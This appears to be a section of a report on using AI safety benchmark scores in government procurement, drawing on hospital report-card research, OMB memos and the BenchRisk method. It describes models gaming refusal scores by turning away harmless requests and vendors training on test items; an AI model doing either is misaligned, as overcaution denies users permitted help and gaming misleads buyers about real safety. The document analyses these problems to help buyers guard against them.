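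Publishers can also share scores with a limited audience. The National Quality Forum describes several degrees of transparency, including confidential reports to a third party for benchmarking and results open only to a defined group, such as members of a health plan. Similarly, an AI evaluator that has not finished checking its judge could share results with developers and a few buyers before it publishes a ranking.

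### Evidence from public reporting on hospitals

Public reporting seems to make some hospitals work harder on the care it covers. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared Wisconsin hospitals named in a public report with others that received a private report or none. The publicly reported hospitals did more to improve their care. A 2005 follow-up found better results in the clinical area the report covered but no significant change in the hospitals' market share, which suggests that managers were protecting their reputation. The researchers did not choose the publicly reported hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the result.

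*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu et al., 2009), a randomised trial, was less encouraging. It assigned 86 hospital organisations in Ontario to early or delayed publication of their results. Early publication did not significantly improve the overall measures of how well hospitals treated heart attacks and heart failure, though deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were somewhat lower in the early group.

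Patients have made little use of such reports. *Use of Public Performance Reports* (Schneider and Epstein, 1998) surveyed 474 heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania, where the state published a guide to the death rates of hospitals and surgeons. Only 12% had known about the guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their hospital or surgeon and said it had much influence on their choice.

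Publication can also harm patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of published heart surgery reports in New York and Pennsylvania. They found that providers became more selective about whom they operated on, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes.

The evidence on patient choice applies least well to AI. A heart patient may have days to decide and only one hospital nearby, while a ministry has months, professional buyers and several vendors that can deliver over the internet. Safety scores will therefore probably affect AI purchases more than hospital scores affected patients' choices, so errors in them will do more harm. The evidence on improvement applies only in part. Like hospitals, developers care about their reputation, but they can raise a score by training on the test items.

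The comparison between surgeons' scores and AI safety scores holds best for side effects. A model can improve its published refusal rate by turning away every request that sounds risky, just as a surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away high-risk patients. Neither score counts the people turned away.

### Matching the use to the fault

A buyer can often keep an imperfect score by asking less of it. How much less depends on the fault:

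| Fault | Use that remains | Use to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Low statistical reliability | Broad bands; a shortlist | Exact ranks; deciding a close contest |
| Narrow content | A minimum requirement on the harms the test covers | Claims about safety in general |
| Several attributes mixed in one score | Separate results for each attribute | Calling one model "safer" because of its total |
| Unknown choice of versions or runs | A reason to test the version on offer | Comparing vendors' published figures |
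| The same marking error for every model | A ranking | A minimum score, until someone has measured the error |
| Marking errors that differ between models by an unknown amount | Finding faults by reading the responses | Any comparison between models |

A buyer can use a benchmark with narrow content if they draw conclusions only about what it covers. For example, an energy supplier can use a benchmark of weapons requests to reject a model that explains how to make a bomb. The benchmark doesn't measure how a model handles refunds, so the supplier can test that separately.

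Broad bands cannot be relied on to correct for unexplained bias between models. They help only if the error is small compared with the width of the band, and nobody knows how large this error is.

An evaluator can still make the comparison by estimating how large the bias could be. Suppose people check samples of every model's responses and find that the judge catches nearly all unsafe ones and wrongly flags between 1% and 4% of safe ones, depending on the model. The judge's errors could then explain a gap of about three points between two models, but not a gap of eight. The publisher could report a gap as real only if it exceeds three points plus a margin for chance.

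A buyer can also use a score to check a minimum requirement if the direction of its error is known. If a judge rarely misses harm but often flags safe responses, a model that passes has met a stricter standard than the buyer set. A model that fails may still be acceptable, so people should read its flagged responses before the buyer rejects it.

### A pass rule for a minimum score

Suppose the energy supplier requires a model to respond safely to at least 95% of harmful requests and tests it on 400 independent items. If the supplier accepts any score of 95% or more, a model with a true rate of 94% will pass about a quarter of the time. A safer rule is to require that the lower end of the score's confidence interval be at least 95%. Because the supplier worries only that the true rate may be too low, it can use a one-sided 95% bound:

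lower bound = score − 1.645 × standard error

For a score of 97%, the standard error is 0.85 points, so the lower bound is 97 − 1.4 = 95.6% and the model passes. For a score of 96%, the standard error is 0.98 points and the lower bound is 94.4%, so the model fails even though its score is above the requirement.

The formula is approximate and becomes less accurate near 100%. An exact calculation puts the pass mark at 388 items out of 400, which is 97%. The stricter rule protects the supplier from weak models but also rejects many good ones:

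| True rate of safe responses | Chance of passing if the mark is 95% | Chance of passing if the mark is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 23% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 56% | 4% |
| 96% | 87% | 19% |
| 97% | 99% | 58% |
| 98% | Nearly 100% | 94% |

A model with a true rate of 97% comfortably meets the requirement but would fail the test about four times in ten. Its vendor could reduce that risk by using more items. With about 630 items, and a pass mark recalculated for that number, the model would fail about two times in ten.

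The supplier could also add a middle category between pass and fail. On this test, a score below 93% is strong evidence that a model falls short, and a score of 97% or higher is strong evidence that it does not. Models that score in between would take a second set of items. The supplier should announce this procedure in advance and count both sets together, because a vendor that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass by luck.

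The rule accounts for chance variation but not for the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a model that responds safely 99% of the time will score about 96% and probably fail. The supplier therefore has to check the judge's accuracy before setting the pass mark.

### Refusal scores in a tender

Once a score earns points in a tender, vendors will try to raise it in the easiest way. For a refusal score, that means making the model refuse more of everything, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. OMB tells US agencies to consider carefully whether the measures behind a contract incentive are correctly tied to the outcomes they want. A refusal rate alone doesn't meet that standard, because an agency also wants the model to answer the public's ordinary questions.

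The buyer can correct this by adding a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Suppose safety is worth 20 points, and a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. The vendor then makes the model more cautious, so that it refuses 98% of the harmful requests but answers only 75% of the harmless ones.

| How the buyer awards the 20 points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
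| In proportion to refusals of harmful requests | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| In proportion to the average of the two results | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The average removes the reward in this case, but it would still reward a vendor that gained ten points on refusal and lost nine on harmless requests, a trade the buyer might not want. It is often better to make refusal a pass-or-fail requirement and award points for answering harmless requests. Vendors then gain nothing from caution beyond the requirement. They also have a reason to stay just above it, so the buyer should set it at a level of refusal the buyer would be content with.

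The harmless requests should come from the buyer's own field and stay hidden until the test. An energy supplier could include questions about killing a pilot light or bleeding a radiator.

### When a score expires

A safety score loses its validity when the vendor changes the model. Even if the model stays the same, the score can lose much of its value as competing models improve and the test no longer distinguishes between them. If all the bidders score between 98% and 100% on a test worth 20 points, at most 0.4 points will separate them, and price will probably decide the contest. The buyer should then keep the test as a minimum requirement and move the points to a harder test.

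US policy already provides for much of this retesting. OMB's April 2025 purchasing memo, M-25-22, requires contract terms that let an agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one falls short. Under the memo, agencies should also decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. For uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires a schedule for periodic reassessments and a procedure for reassessing systems after significant modifications.

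GSA's new contract clause requires vendors to give notice of some changes that weaken safety, and Will reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. Ending a contract can still be expensive for the government, because if GSA terminates one for cause, the clause limits the vendor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system to 25% of the affected order. Agencies therefore have a financial reason to identify a weak model before the award.

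A contract could state that a score lapses when the version identifier changes or after six months, whichever comes first, and that the old version stays available until the new one passes. The buyer should also plan for false alarms. A model with a true rate of 98% has a 94% chance of passing the supplier's stricter test each time. If the supplier repeats the test with new items every quarter for two years, the model has about a 40% chance of failing at least once even if it hasn't changed. A single failure should therefore prompt a retest with a second set of items and a review of the failed responses. Suspension makes sense if the second set confirms the problem or if the failures are serious.

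### Vendors that train on the test

Retesting is of little use if the vendor has trained its model on the test items, and US guidance on this has changed. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) contained a paragraph headed "Overfitting to Known Test Data", which is when a model learns a test's particular items and does worse on new ones. The memo said that agencies testing AI on data the developer might have should ensure, as appropriate, that the vendor was not training directly on that data.

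Six months later, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, required agencies to run independent evaluations of AI that affected rights or safety, using data the agencies had defined themselves. The vendor was not supposed to have access to that data, "to the extent practicable". Agencies also had to consider whether they needed the vendor to disclose any overlap between its test data and its training data.

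M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 in April 2025. It keeps the rule on access and strengthens it in some ways, since the rule now applies to AI purchases generally and OMB dropped the words "to the extent practicable". But the main text of M-25-22 has no paragraph on overfitting and doesn't mention disclosure of overlap. The rule protects an agency's own hidden test, but it doesn't help with the public benchmark scores on a vendor's model card, even though public benchmarks give the vendor the best opportunity to train on the items. An agency that wants to use such a score has to ask the vendor about overlap.

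The companion memo also makes the rule on access harder to follow. Agencies must test AI before deploying it for a use that affects rights or safety. If they lack access to the model, OMB lets them query the service themselves or give the vendor their evaluation data and obtain the results. The second option gives the vendor the test items that M-25-22 says it should not have. An agency can comply with both memos by querying the service through its own account and replacing the items afterwards.

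Public comparison has lost some protection as well. Under M-24-18, contracts for AI that affected rights or safety could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested it and what they found. M-25-22 protects disclosure of the vendor's testing and its results only within the government. A contract could therefore let agencies warn one another about a failed test but prevent them from telling the public.

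### BenchRisk

A buyer who has to judge an unfamiliar benchmark could start from BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues' method for scoring benchmarks. They adapted it from NIST's process for managing information security risks. They went through the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 "failure modes", which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a real decision, and 196 "mitigations", which are precautions against them.

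Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and its risk is its severity multiplied by its likelihood. The likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and each mitigation reduces severity, likelihood or both. For example, a benchmark that refuses tests on demand reduces the risk of unlimited reruns from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3) and earns 0.56 points. A second mitigation that halved the remaining likelihood would reduce the risk to 0.12.

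The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. Longevity concerns whether results stay trustworthy over time, correctness concerns bias, comprehensiveness concerns coverage, consistency concerns chance variation, and intelligibility concerns whether users understand the results. None of them corresponds directly to construct validity. The scores for five benchmarks discussed earlier were:

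| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ToxiGen | 10 | 52 | 34 | 82 | 66 | 49 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

AILuminate had the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. Longevity was the most common weakness, and only AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private, a privately held set of reasoning puzzles, scored above 28 on it. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academics publishing their data so that others can reproduce the results, which is good for science but lets developers train on the test items. Sixteen of the benchmarks did nothing to mitigate the risk of defining their task too broadly to cover it properly.

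These scores depend heavily on expert judgement, because experts estimated how severe each failure mode is and how much each mitigation helps. Other experts might choose different values, which could change the ranking. Deciding whether a benchmark has a mitigation also takes judgement. When five of the researchers assessed BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, and their kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement. Most disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or from questions without an objective answer.

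The researchers also had a stake in some results. Three of the 26 benchmarks share an author with BenchRisk: AILuminate, BBQ and an early MLCommons benchmark. The last scored only 41, so the method did not favour all three. In future versions, developers will be able to score their own benchmarks, and BenchRisk's maintainers will not ask them for evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that developers know their own benchmarks best, but developers competing for buyers' attention also have a reason to score generously.

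A high BenchRisk score means a benchmark's developers have taken precautions, which doesn't prove that the precautions worked. AILuminate scored 81 for consistency, yet its developers say the error band around a result can span several grades. The BenchRisk researchers tried to check the longevity scores against how quickly models had mastered seven older benchmarks, but considered the sample far too small to draw a conclusion. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask a benchmark's publisher than as a ranking of benchmarks.

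### Endorsing and retiring measures

Health care went further and had an outside body approve measures. The National Quality Forum judged each one against four criteria: whether the subject was important, whether the measure was scientifically acceptable, whether organisations could feasibly collect the data, and whether people could use the results. A measure had to meet the first two. The Forum also required developers to publish each measure's specifications.

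Endorsement was not permanent, and the Forum reviewed each measure every three years. Under its 2012 guidance, reviewers asked whether anyone was using the measure and whether care had improved. They weighed those benefits against any evidence of harm, such as hospitals avoiding difficult patients.

The task force left it to reviewers to decide whether to retire a measure that no one had used by the time of its review. Measures often went unused because their developers had no power to make hospitals or insurers adopt them, and the task force didn't want to lose good measures for that reason. Evidence of harm could not end an endorsement by itself either, because it belonged to the fourth criterion, which a measure did not have to pass.

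The National Quality Forum's endorsement covered a measure but not how publishers displayed the results. The same measure could appear as stars for patients and as a number for insurers, and the Forum's committees were not set up to decide which display was best. In 2011 the Forum created a separate partnership to advise the government on which measures suited particular programmes. An equivalent body for AI would also need to approve a benchmark for a stated use, because a benchmark that supports a minimum requirement may not support a ranking.

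No organisation appears to do this for AI safety scores. BenchRisk rates benchmarks but has no authority to withdraw one, and CAISI's agreement to help GSA select benchmarks concerns the government's own platform. MLCommons writes rules for its own tests. An endorsing body would also have to solve a problem that the Forum largely avoided, because developers can train on an AI benchmark if everything about it is published. The body could have independent reviewers inspect the hidden items and the judge in confidence, and it could make each endorsement expire on a set date unless the benchmark passes a new review.
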